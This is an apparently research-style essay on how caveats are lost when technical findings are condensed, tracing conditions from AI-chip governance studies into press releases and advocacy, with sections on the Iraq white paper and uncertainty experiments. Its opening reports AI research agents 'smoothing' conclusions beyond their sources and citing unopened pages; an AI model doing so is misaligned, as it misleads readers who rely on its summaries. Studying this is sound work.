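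The newest of these models date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied a related problem in newer systems, which search for documents and combine them into a long report. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. For each conclusion, one software agent searches those documents for supporting evidence, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. An automated judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

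The researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of their four test sets, 27 per cent of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 52 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 4 or 5 were much rarer, at 2 per cent for Sol, 4 per cent for Opus and 35 per cent for Gemini.

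Singha Roy and colleagues attribute some of the smoothing to systems that cite pages they have barely used. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. But Luna's scores were nearly as good as Sol's and much better than Gemini's, so citing unopened pages cannot explain most of the difference between systems.

The results are hard to compare with those of Peters and Chin-Yee, who used human coders and looked at one source at a time. They recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but in the 2026 test the two Claude models smoothed roughly twice as many conclusions as the two OpenAI models. The different tasks may explain this. Either way, a ranking from early 2025 is a poor guide to which tool to trust now.

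### Passing on a risk by word of mouth

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) followed information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, through 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles and then discussed the subject with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information.

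In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second speaker passed on 13, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the chain added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Across the chains, the heaviest losses came at the first two steps. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing each time someone passed the message on.

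The chains also grew less alike. On average, 53 per cent of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first step, and 87 per cent by the tenth. Every chain started with the same articles, but one ended up concentrating on breast-feeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

Warnings lasted longer than reassurances. The curves that the researchers fitted to their data give the share of the original number of statements left at position p in the chain as p^−0.62 for negative statements and p^−0.96 for positive ones. At the tenth position, that is

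10^−0.62 ≈ 0.24

for the negative statements and

10^−0.96 ≈ 0.11

for the positive ones. A message that began with equal numbers of each would therefore end with about twice as many warnings as reassurances.

People also adjusted the message to suit their own opinions. Those who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to cut the reassuring statements and add alarming ones, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners, in turn, moved towards the message they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with the equation

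new view = old view + s × (message − old view)

where 0 means no danger, 1 means extreme danger, and s measures how easily people are swayed. The experiment put s at about 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message at 0.8 would move to 0.58. In computer simulations based on this equation, groups of like-minded people gradually turned even a neutral message into one that matched their original opinion.

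The participants were laypeople talking from memory about a substance they had known nothing about. Someone writing a policy summary can reread the study, so the rate of loss in the experiment is not a good estimate for written documents. It is more relevant to an oral briefing that an aide later describes to a colleague.

### The Iraq estimate and its public version

In October 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on using force against Iraq, the CIA released a white paper on Iraq's weapons. It was the public version of a classified National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of assessment that American intelligence agencies produce. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a report on prewar intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee concluded that removing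 caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

Many of the changes were small. The agencies wrote "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes in the estimate, but only "Iraq has continued" them in the white paper. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) lists five key findings that lost "we judge" or "we assess". Officials told Senate staff that they had cut the phrases "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer seemed appropriate. An editor could make that change in good faith, but "we judge" had marked the statement as the agencies' inference, and the officials put nothing in its place.

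Style is a less convincing explanation for some of the other cuts. In the estimate, the agencies admitted they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile and put it at between 100 and 500 metric tons. The white paper omits that admission and changes the range to "a few hundred metric tons", but keeps the word "probably". The Air Force's intelligence director, whose agency had the main responsibility for analysing drone technology, had disputed the claim that Iraq probably intended its drones for biological attacks. The public version leaves out his dissent, along with a box of confidence levels in which the agencies acknowledged low confidence in their ability to tell when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons.

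In the white paper, someone also added the words "potentially against the US Homeland" to the classified text's list of ways Iraq could deliver biological weapons. According to a committee aide, when Senate staff asked who had added the phrase, neither CIA director George Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could say.

Critics of the white paper also left things out. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. Most did, but the Carnegie Endowment also found omissions that made the public version less alarming. For example, it left out the agencies' view that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Carnegie itself quoted the white paper's claim that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons as an example of certainty replacing doubt, but cut the sentence off before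 the words "probably including" and a list of agents. Carnegie's point holds because the claim about production was still unqualified, but its readers couldn't see that the white paper had kept a hedge about the particular agents.

The white paper would still have been incorrect if every deleted phrase had been restored. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the agencies' main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence. The committee also found that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainties to policymakers in the classified estimate itself, despite its many caveats.

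The white paper was also only partly a summary. Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft existed in July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials later merged the white paper with declassified parts of the estimate. Some of the differences may therefore come from combining two texts, although the officials' explanation for removing "we judge" shows that they did edit out qualifications.

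### Do these results apply to technical readiness?

The finding that a third of health press releases exaggerated can't be assumed to apply to press releases about chip controls. Researchers can check the wording of a health press release against the original study years later, because a study that found only a correlation in 2011 is still evidence only of a correlation. But a technology's readiness changes, as it did for location software between 2024 and 2026. Stronger wording in a later document may therefore be an exaggeration or an update, and to tell which, a researcher would need to know the state of the technology on the day each document appeared.

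A study of readiness would also have to count both overstatements and understatements. Sumner and colleagues looked only for claims that went further than the paper. Their method, applied to the Chip Security Act, would catch a supporter who called an uncertain technology "proven" but miss an opponent who called a tested one "untested".

The finding that exaggeration often starts in the press release probably also applies to AI governance research, because it depends more on how journalists work than on the subject. Coverage of Sastry and colleagues' paper only partly fits this pattern, since one outlet copied the University of Cambridge's wording but several others wrote "kill switch", which the university had avoided. The link between press releases and exaggeration is likely weaker for advocacy groups, since their staff may read the full study and choose what to use.

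It is less certain that caveats do no harm to coverage outside health news. The press officers who worked with Adams and colleagues wanted journalists to notice a study, and a caveat about cause and effect leaves most of the story intact. An advocate wants a legislator to support a bill, and admitting that a well-funded smuggler could defeat the mechanism might reduce that support more than a caveat about correlation reduces news coverage. None of these studies measured the effect of caveats on legislators' support.

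Moussaïd and colleagues observed that warnings tend to outlast reassurances, but this cannot explain how location verification came to be called "proven". They also found that people adjust a message to suit their existing views. That finding fits the chip debate better, because supporters would pass on the evidence of feasibility and opponents would pass on the doubts. However, the people in the experiment had no stake in the outcome, whereas advocates often leave things out deliberately.

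The results on language models are the easiest to apply, since a legislative aide can use the same tools to summarize a chip paper. A model that turns "could be performed" into "effective" could well turn "feasible" into "works". It is unknown how often current models would also omit the attacker, the missing registry or the need for inspections. Researchers could find out fairly easily by having the models summarize a set of technical governance papers and counting the conditions the summaries keep.

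## Which caveats disappear, and what survives?

A fair count of lost caveats needs a fixed procedure, because anyone who looks for them will find some. Claim tracing follows one finding through successive documents and records which of its conditions each one keeps. Tracing nine conditions from the three chip studies into shorter documents gives 25 comparisons. The condition survived in full in four of them and in a weaker form in nine. Conditions about attackers, inspections and development time were preserved least well, while the uncertainty around a number was preserved best. A condition seems most likely to survive when the writer needs it to explain what someone should do.

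### How to trace a claim

The procedure has six steps.

1. Write out the finding with every condition that the researchers attach to it. The main finding of the IAPS paper, for example, becomes "software can cheaply show that a chip is outside a restricted country, unless its owner has the skill and money to fake the result".
2. Classify each condition as a matter of threat model, readiness, scope, dependency, range, or time and cost.
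3. Find the passage in each later document that reports the finding.
4. Record what happened to the condition in that passage. It is kept if a reader could state it correctly afterwards, weakened if the reader gets only a milder or vaguer version, absent if the reader gets nothing, and contradicted if the passage cannot be true while the condition holds.
5. Have a second person repeat step 4 without seeing the first person's answers.
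6. Report how often the two agreed, and the share of conditions kept for each kind.

A reviewer has to list the conditions before reading the short documents, because someone who starts with those documents will tend to notice only the conditions that are missing from them.

Caveats can also become outdated. A journalist covering Nvidia's new tracking requirement in late 2026, as in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, had no reason to repeat IAPS's 2024 doubts about readiness. This is why none of the nine conditions concerns whether anyone has built the location software.

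Simple percentages make agreement between two coders look better than it is, because people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. Suppose that two people agree on 22 of the 25 comparisons, or 88 per cent. If they give each answer about as often as it appears in the table below, they would agree on 35 per cent by chance, so kappa is

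(0.88 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.82

Trained coders often disagree about how certain a claim sounds. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) trained annotators to rate the certainty expressed in scientific findings. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, the annotators reached 0.67 for whole sentences and an average of 0.57 for particular aspects of them. An earlier study of certainty in news had reached a kappa of only 0.41. Some disagreement is normal even among careful readers, so a claim tracer who reports none probably hasn't had a second person code the claims.

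### Nine conditions from three studies

The conditions for the CNAS report on on-chip mechanisms come from its executive summary, so that summary is the baseline for comparison with two shorter documents, CNAS's press release and Castro's article against the proposal.

The shorter texts compared with the IAPS paper on location verification are its executive summary, the CAIS Action Fund's case for the Chip Security Act, and Infobae's news story *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Fund and Infobae may have relied on sources other than IAPS, so their entries show what a reader would learn but not who removed the condition.

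For the smuggling estimate, the documents are the executive summary, the press release, the same page from the Fund, and the commentator Kellerman's newsletter, *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. A dash in the table means there is no document of that type to compare.

| Study | Condition | Executive summary | Press release | Advocate | News or commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Engineers must harden the chips first | Starting point | Weakened | Absent | – |
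| CNAS | The security needed depends on the attacker | Starting point | Absent | Absent | – |
| CNAS | Adequate hardware security takes 18 months to four years | Starting point | Absent | Absent | – |
| CNAS | Someone must track owners and, where necessary, inspect chips | Starting point | Absent | Absent | – |
| IAPS | Capable owners could cheat | Weakened | – | Contradicted | Weakened |
| IAPS | A chip registry would make cheating much harder | Kept | – | Absent | Absent |
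| IAPS | The method is ready for ruling out a country, not for finding chips anywhere | Weakened | – | Weakened | Absent |
| Grunewald and Fist | The total could be 10,000 or several hundred thousand | Kept | Kept | Absent | Weakened |
| Grunewald and Fist | The total is an extrapolation, not a count of confirmed cases | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |

The share of conditions kept in full is

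4 ÷ 25 = 16 per cent

and the share kept at least in part is

(4 + 9) ÷ 25 = 52 per cent

The executive summaries kept three of five conditions, and the press releases kept one of six. The advocates, the news story and the newsletter kept none of 14. Much of the loss therefore happened inside the organisations that published the research, before outsiders rewrote it.

| Kind of condition | Comparisons | Kept | Weakened | Absent or contradicted |
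|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Readiness | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dependency | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Scope | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Range and meaning of an estimate | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The two caveats about the smuggling estimate survived at least partly in seven of eight comparisons, while the seven caveats about mechanisms survived at least partly in six of 17.

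No second coder has checked these entries, and at least five could reasonably be coded differently. IAPS's executive summary says that a registry would give regulators "more effective tools", but not that cheating is easier without one. A strict coder would call that caveat weakened, which lowers the share kept to 12 per cent. A lenient coder might accept CNAS's advice to "build and harden" security features as a full statement of the hardening condition, which raises the share to 20 per cent. The Fund's word "secure" contradicts IAPS only if it refers to cheating rather than privacy. The other two entries depend on whether "estimated" is enough to show that a number is not a count. If it isn't, the share kept at least in part falls from 52 to 44 per cent.

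These shares illustrate the method and do not estimate a general rate. The three studies are useful here because they are well documented, largely as a result of arguments about them. The shares also depend on which conditions are counted. Adding a tenth, that Grunewald and Fist probably underestimated the difficulty of smuggling, would cut the share kept to 4 ÷ 29, or 14 per cent, because it is absent from all four shorter documents.

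### What seemed likely to disappear

Five kinds of caveat seemed likely to disappear: the threat model, the hardening that chips still need, dependencies such as registries and inspections, the narrower problem that a technology actually solves, and the upper end of a time estimate. Most of them did disappear, though not always in the expected way.

Only the executive summary kept CNAS's point that the security needed depends on the attacker. IAPS's warning about cheating survived slightly better, but only as a comparison between methods. IAPS's own summary ranks delay-based checks above GPS, and Infobae ranks them above the bill's other options. Neither ranking shows whether delay-based checks are good enough.

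The hardening condition is a partial exception, because a weaker version reached the press release and Axios still mentioned it in 2026.

Dependencies mostly disappeared, but audits survived with a different purpose. CNAS wanted inspections to catch tampering, while the Fund offers audits as the alternative for data centres with no outside connection. A reader checking the Fund's page for inspections would find them and could easily miss the change in purpose.

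Infobae's story says the bill would only reveal where diverted processors are, not disable them. It is right about disabling, but it misses the narrower problem by treating finding a chip as the easy part. IAPS thought the technology was ready only to rule out a country as a chip's location. Senator Warren's one-sentence version, quoted by Eastland, was closer to IAPS's view because she asked only to know the country.

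The expectation that writers would drop only the upper end of the time estimate was wrong. No document promised hardened chips in 18 months, because the press release and Castro's article left out the whole estimate. They also left out a plainer statement near the end of CNAS's summary that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case".

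The upper end of the smuggling estimate survived. Grunewald and Fist put the smuggled share of the computing power China acquired in 2024 at between 1 and 30 per cent for running AI models and between 1 and 40 per cent for training them. Kellerman gives the medians of 6 and 10 per cent, then adds that "higher end estimates" would raise them to 30 and 40. He never mentions the lower bound of 1 per cent, and his wording suggests that other, more pessimistic estimates exist, although all of these figures come from the same model.

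Kellerman also changed what the percentages measure by presenting them as shares of China's "total" capacity, which would include chips bought in earlier years. The mistake is easy to make because CNAS's sentence starts with computing power "acquired" in 2024 and then refers to China's "capacity". Claim tracing finds only the losses that someone thought to list, and no condition in the table covers this one.

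### What seemed likely to survive

A mechanism's name, the claim that its components already exist, the central number, the recommendation and one-word hedges each survived in some documents but not in others, although all had seemed likely to survive.

General terms survived more often than specific ones. CNAS used "on-chip governance" in its press release but not "operating licence". Kellerman calls remote disabling "an emergency self-destruct button", which is even less accurate than "kill switch" because a chip with an expired licence can work again once the owner renews it.

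The claim about existing components was poorly preserved where it should have been most likely to survive. CNAS's executive summary describes much of the required functionality as "already widely deployed", but the press release asks companies to build "additional security features", and Castro writes about "new technical measures". The claim did survive in the debate over location checks, where the Fund refers to "existing security features of advanced AI chips" and Transformer quotes Grunewald on a feature that lets modern chips prove their identity.

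All four documents about the smuggling estimate give its central figure of 140,000. But neither the Fund nor Infobae gives IAPS's figure of less than $1,000,000 for a location system, and CNAS's figure of 18 months also disappeared. Numbers describing the size of a problem may be more likely to be repeated than numbers describing what a solution would require, but three numbers are too few to be sure.

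Recommendations do not always survive. The first CNAS press release includes all six, but the release on smuggling mentions a six-part plan and describes only due diligence by companies, rewards and lawsuits for whistleblowers, and a larger enforcement budget. It leaves out a requirement to notify the government of exports, better sharing of intelligence, and location verification. CNAS issued the release in June 2025, less than a month after members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act. A journalist who read only the release would not have learned that the paper endorsed location verification, the bill's central idea.

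A recommendation can also survive in a stronger form. IAPS advised chip companies only to experiment with location checks. Grunewald and Fist wanted the government to encourage them through existing export licences, by requiring some foreign buyers to prove periodically that their chips were not in China. The Fund wants a new law requiring verification. Advocates may ask for more than a study recommends, but the study then supports only part of their request.

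Small hedging words usually survived. CNAS kept "could help" in its 2024 press release and "likely" in its 2025 one, and the Fund kept "estimated". The exception is IAPS's web page announcing the paper by Grunewald and Fist. According to the paper, smuggling has "likely" happened on a scale that undermines American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. The web page drops "likely" and describes evidence of substantial smuggling, "undermining U.S. national security", so the harm is now to national security rather than to a policy. CNAS also changed the harm to national security in the headline of its release, but qualified it with "may".

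A hedge that survives may still convey little uncertainty. In the ratings that Pei and Jurgens collected, sentences that hedged a number sounded only a little less certain than others, while sentences that hedged whether something happened sounded much less certain. The Fund writes that an estimated 140,000 chips "were smuggled", which hedges only the number. CNAS's press release uses the stronger hedge, saying that the chips "may have been smuggled".

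### Why some conditions last longer

One possible reason is that a writer can cut a separate sentence without touching the finding. The smuggling estimate fits this explanation well. Grunewald and Fist gave the range and the median in one sentence and the warning about confirmed cases two sentences later. The press release included the range and the median but not the warning. But the Fund used only the median, even though the range was in the same sentence, and Infobae gave the bill's inability to disable chips its own short paragraph. A caveat in a separate sentence is easy to cut, but a writer will only cut it if they want the space.

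Some conditions also need background to make sense. CNAS's three adversarial settings mean little to a reader who does not know why an attacker's fear of being caught affects the design of a chip. IAPS replaced its version of this condition with a familiar comparison to GPS. Background can be included when there is room for it. Transformer, for example, explains delay-based checks by describing an imaginary chip in Malaysia answering a server. However, the hardening condition needs hardly any background, and it still survived poorly.

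A short name does not guarantee survival. "Chip registry" survived in IAPS's executive summary, but the even shorter "inspections" disappeared from both documents that condensed the CNAS report. The best evidence that reusable wording helps is the warning about confirmed cases, because its original wording is hard to reuse. It describes the estimate as a distribution of outcomes "rather than a summation of confirmed smuggling cases". Epoch AI later worded a related warning more neatly, calling its total of alleged diversions "neither a ceiling nor a floor" on actual smuggling. Whether other writers will repeat that phrase is unknown.

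The best explanation is that writers keep the conditions their recommendations depend on. CNAS's 2024 press release is almost a list of actions, and the conditions that survived are attached to those actions. Companies should "harden" security features, and two government departments should adopt flexible export licences "to support a staged rollout". In the executive summary, the staged rollout was only part of the background to that recommendation, so somebody moved it into the recommendation itself. The three settings, the time estimate and the inspections, which are not part of any of the six headline recommendations, all disappeared.

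The Fund's treatment of audits also fits the pattern, because audits answer the objection that the bill would be unworkable for data centres with no outside connection. The range of the smuggling estimate is an exception, because the Fund left it out even though it would have supported the bill. Perhaps nobody at the Fund saw the range as an argument for the bill, or perhaps a single number looked tidier.

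### What opponents drop

If writers keep what their recommendations depend on, opponents and supporters should drop different conditions. Castro's article and the CNAS press release condense the same report, so they can be compared.

Castro's article leaves out the hardening, staged introduction and protection of users' privacy mentioned in the CNAS press release, all of which make the proposal sound more careful. But it keeps two limits that the press release omits. It explains that data centres would renew the licences, while the press release refers only to AI chips in general. It also says that a regulator might refuse a renewal if an owner uses chips for unauthorised purposes or refuses to report on their use. The first limit makes the proposal look narrower, so Castro was not simply removing whatever weakened his case. He had to describe the licence in some detail to attack it, and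 that description included some of its limits.

Both documents omit the three adversarial settings, the time estimate and the need for inspections. The expectation is therefore only partly right, because the two sides differ over the conditions that make a policy look safe or threatening but omit many of the same engineering details.

In the argument over smuggling, supporters of controls tend to drop the warning that 140,000 is not a count of confirmed cases. Nvidia, by contrast, considered only the cases that had been found. According to Infobae, it said in October 2026 that the diversion found by the authorities and the media was insignificant, a drop in the ocean beside the computing capacity China already has. Grunewald and Fist had warned that a lack of detailed data on large-scale smuggling "does not necessarily prove its absence", partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security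 had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia.

### Software that detects changes in certainty

Tracing nine conditions by hand is easy, but tracing thousands would need software. Pei and Jurgens built an early tool for part of the job. They collected findings from scientific abstracts and American news stories, and had annotators rate the certainty of each on a six-point scale. The annotators also judged six aspects separately: numbers, the extent of an effect, probability, the conditions under which a finding holds, the writer's framing, and suggestions for action. Pei and Jurgens then trained a language model to predict the ratings.

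Counting hedging words such as "may" and "possibly" is a poor way to measure uncertainty. The number of hedges had a correlation of 0.55 with the annotators' ratings, accounting for about 30 per cent of the variation (0.55² ≈ 0.30). For example, the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" is plainly uncertain but contains no word from the researchers' list of hedges. The trained model reached a correlation of 0.63, or 0.57 on findings chosen at random. This was better, but still far from reliable on any single sentence.

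Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with descriptions of the same findings in the news, and the news versions sounded less certain on average. This is compatible with the exaggeration that Sumner and colleagues found in health news, because a story can add "may" to one claim and still apply a result from mice to people. The comparison begins with the abstract, so it doesn't count conditions that the scientists had already left out.

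The larger problem for technical caveats is that a sentence can state a condition without expressing doubt. The annotators marked fewer than 10 per cent of the conditions they found as uncertain. For example, "The mechanism works if engineers harden the chip" is a confident sentence with or without the "if" clause. A certainty score might therefore barely change when the most important caveat disappears. The annotators also recorded whether a condition was present, so comparing that record between a study and its summary might catch some deletions. It would still miss conditions that appear in a different sentence from the claim they qualify. Of the nine in the table, only the range of the smuggling estimate shares a sentence with the number it qualifies.

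The system that Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett used in 2026 to measure "smoothed" conclusions comes closer to claim tracing because it also searches for evidence against a conclusion. It could in principle link the phrase "proven technology" to a warning several pages into a paper. Before using it on press releases and one-pagers, researchers would need to check its automated scores against human coders who had listed the conditions in advance.

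## Does a lost caveat change decisions, and when is it right to leave one out?

A writer can safely leave out a caveat if knowing it would not change what the reader does. This depends on what the reader is choosing between, so a caveat that makes no difference to a yes-or-no vote may still matter to the design of a rule. Experiments show that people in development agencies spend money differently when they see how uncertain a result is, and that giving a range reduces trust only slightly. Nobody has shown that a missing caveat changed what happened to the Chip Security Act.

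### A test for a single caveat

Suppose a legislator has to decide whether to require a mechanism on every exported AI chip. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The mandate is worth +10 if the mechanism holds up and −15 if it fails, because failure wastes money and leaves officials trusting a check that smugglers can beat. Waiting is worth 0. If p is the chance that the mechanism holds up, the expected value of the mandate is

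10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

which is above zero only if p is more than 0.6. The mandate is therefore the better choice only above a 60 per cent chance of success.

Now suppose a one-page summary leads the legislator to put the chance at 95 per cent, and a caveat would lower it to 75. The value of the mandate would fall from 8.75 to 3.75, which is still better than waiting, so the writer can leave the caveat out. A caveat that lowers the chance from 75 to 50 per cent is similar in size, but it has to stay because it takes the chance below 60 per cent. The value falls from 3.75 to −2.5, and the legislator should now wait.

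Economists who evaluate health programmes use a similar method called threshold analysis. *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* describes it as asking what value an input would need to take to change the decision.

Caveats need to be tested together as well as one at a time. Suppose one caveat lowers any estimate of success by about a fifth, and another lowers it by a third. The first alone would reduce an estimate of 95 per cent to 75 per cent, and the second alone would reduce it to 63 per cent, so neither seems to matter. Together they reduce it to 50 per cent. A writer who checked each caveat separately and left both out would mislead the reader.

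Readers also have different thresholds. For a legislator who puts the loss from failure at 40 instead of 15, the mandate is worthwhile only above an 80 per cent chance of success, and even the first caveat changes the decision. A one-pager goes to many offices, so its writer has to consider the more cautious readers too.

The hardest part is finding the numbers. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski complained that experts had recognised the uncertainties about the pandemic in words but had not measured them well. IAPS likewise warned that capable owners could cheat a location check, but that risk has not been measured well either. Without published results from people trying to cheat, no one knows how much the risk lowers the chance of success, so it is safer to keep the caveat.

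### Partial success and staged rules

Few mechanisms simply work or fail. IAPS expected location checks to stop most smuggling but miss some well-funded smugglers. Suppose that this outcome is worth +4, and that the chances are 50 per cent for full success, 30 per cent for partial success and 20 per cent for failure. The mandate is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 15 = 3.2

so it is better than waiting, even though the chance of full success is below 60 per cent. The caveat about well-funded smugglers no longer decides whether to pass the law. It could still decide whether to pay for inspectors, who would catch some of what the software misses.

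A staged rule changes the calculation more. Suppose the government can first run a trial that costs 1 and reliably shows whether the mechanism works, then impose the mandate only if it does. This option is worth 10p − 1.

| Chance of success | Mandate now | Trial first | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.75 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 3.75 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 4 | 0 |

The effects of the two caveats are now reversed. The one that lowers the chance from 95 to 75 per cent changes the best choice from an immediate mandate to a trial. The one that lowers it from 75 to 50 changes nothing, because in this example a trial is best for any chance between 10 and about 93 per cent. A real trial would be less informative, especially if all the participants were honest customers.

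The House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* is partly staged. The version introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, a year to assess further mechanisms, and then up to two more years to require any that it chose. The first stage was compulsory rather than a trial, but it covered only techniques that were already feasible. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's 2026 version allows a year for the first stage and adds the words "to the maximum extent practicable".

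Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, also raises a caveat about the bill's "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move smuggled chips out or bring missing ones back. Few legislators would vote against the bill over this, but it is a good reason to make the audits unannounced.

### Do readers lose trust when they see the uncertainty?

Writers who cut caveats may fear that admitting uncertainty makes readers trust them less. In five experiments with 5,780 people, mostly in Britain, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found that whether it does depends on how the writer expresses the uncertainty (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). The first experiment used short texts about unemployment, tigers in India and global warming. Some people saw only a central figure, such as 1,484,000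 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

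Only the verbal warning made a statistically significant difference. In the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning by 0.55. The fifth experiment was on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. Those who saw a range considered the rate less certain but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

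The third experiment is the most relevant to the smuggling estimate because it also tested a very wide range. People read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Adding the range to the central figure did not significantly lower trust, but giving the range alone did. CNAS could therefore probably keep its median of 140,000 and its range without losing many readers' confidence, although its range is even wider.

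In the same experiment, people who read "an estimated 116,000" considered the number just as certain as those who read "116,000". This suggests that the word "estimated" in the CAIS Action Fund's "estimated 140,000 chips" does not make readers see the figure as less certain. The result also supports the stricter coding of the traced claims, in which "estimated" does not count as a warning.

The result for verbal warnings is worrying because most technical caveats are verbal. But the warnings in the experiments were vague and gave no reason why the figure might be wrong. No participant read a caveat like "A smuggler with enough money could fake the chip's location," which specifies who might defeat the check and how. Trusting an uncertain number less is also reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge, so a fall in trust is not always bad.

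### How officials use uncertain results

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied people closer to policy decisions. Their 400 participants came from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Vivalt and Coville note that more senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these.

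Participants first said how much they expected a programme to raise school enrolment, and how likely they thought other outcomes were. They then saw invented study results and gave a new estimate. The researchers measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the study result, much as Moussaïd and colleagues had done for spoken messages. Their measure, k, is 0 for someone who ignores the study and 1 for someone who adopts its result. On average, k was about 0.17 higher when the result was better than the participant had expected. Among people whose k was between 0 and 1, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

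Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville's abstract calls them "relatively insensitive to confidence intervals", but doesn't mention that the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on good news. Only one of three regression tests was statistically significant, though a separate estimate of each person's bias pointed in the same direction.

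In a simulation with six new studies, the two biases together led people to expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, when weighing the evidence correctly would have given 4.1. Their 95 per cent interval was also too narrow, at 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on these figures.

Greater uncertainty changed how people allocated money in an experiment with 308 participants. They divided a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Some saw results for cash transfers with a margin of 2 percentage points either way, and others saw a margin of 5. Those who saw the wider margin gave 8.4 percentage points less of their money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. This is the best direct evidence that cutting an uncertainty from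 a summary can change a decision. Giving more to research also resembles choosing a trial over an immediate mandate.

People may respond better to uncertainty when it is presented in a form they understand. In a follow-up experiment, 877 online workers bid for the results of studies with different levels of precision. Someone who valued the information correctly would have paid about eight times as much for the most precise results as for the least precise. The workers offered only about 30 per cent more for the most precise results when they saw confidence intervals, and about 75 per cent more when they saw the equivalent sample sizes.

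None of these experiments involved members of Congress or their staff. The closest study that Vivalt and Coville cite tested whether evidence that a policy worked led mayors to adopt it. Nobody seems to have given legislative staff two versions of a technical summary, one with the important caveat and one without, and compared their recommendations.

### The case for leaving caveats out

A legislative aide may have only a few minutes to read a one-pager. If it lists all nine of the conditions traced earlier, the aide has to guess which ones matter. The aide may miss a warning about attackers among notes on registries and server costs, or stop reading before reaching it. Leaving out the less important conditions makes the important ones easier to find.

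There is little evidence about how many caveats are too many. Adams and colleagues found that adding a caveat to a health press release did not significantly reduce coverage, but they suggested only one per release.

Writers may also be giving their readers what they ask for. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls a fellow economist telling him that clients need a single number, not a range. A former director of the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to be very displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official forecasts. In 2017, the office predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range.

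Manski finds most of the arguments for this practice weak. People differ in how well they cope with uncertainty, so it is wrong to assume that readers in general can't. Treating one scenario as certain simplifies a decision but can also make it worse. He suggests that the office publish a low and a high estimate, along with a single number if it must. He admits that his evidence about what Congress wants is mostly anecdotal.

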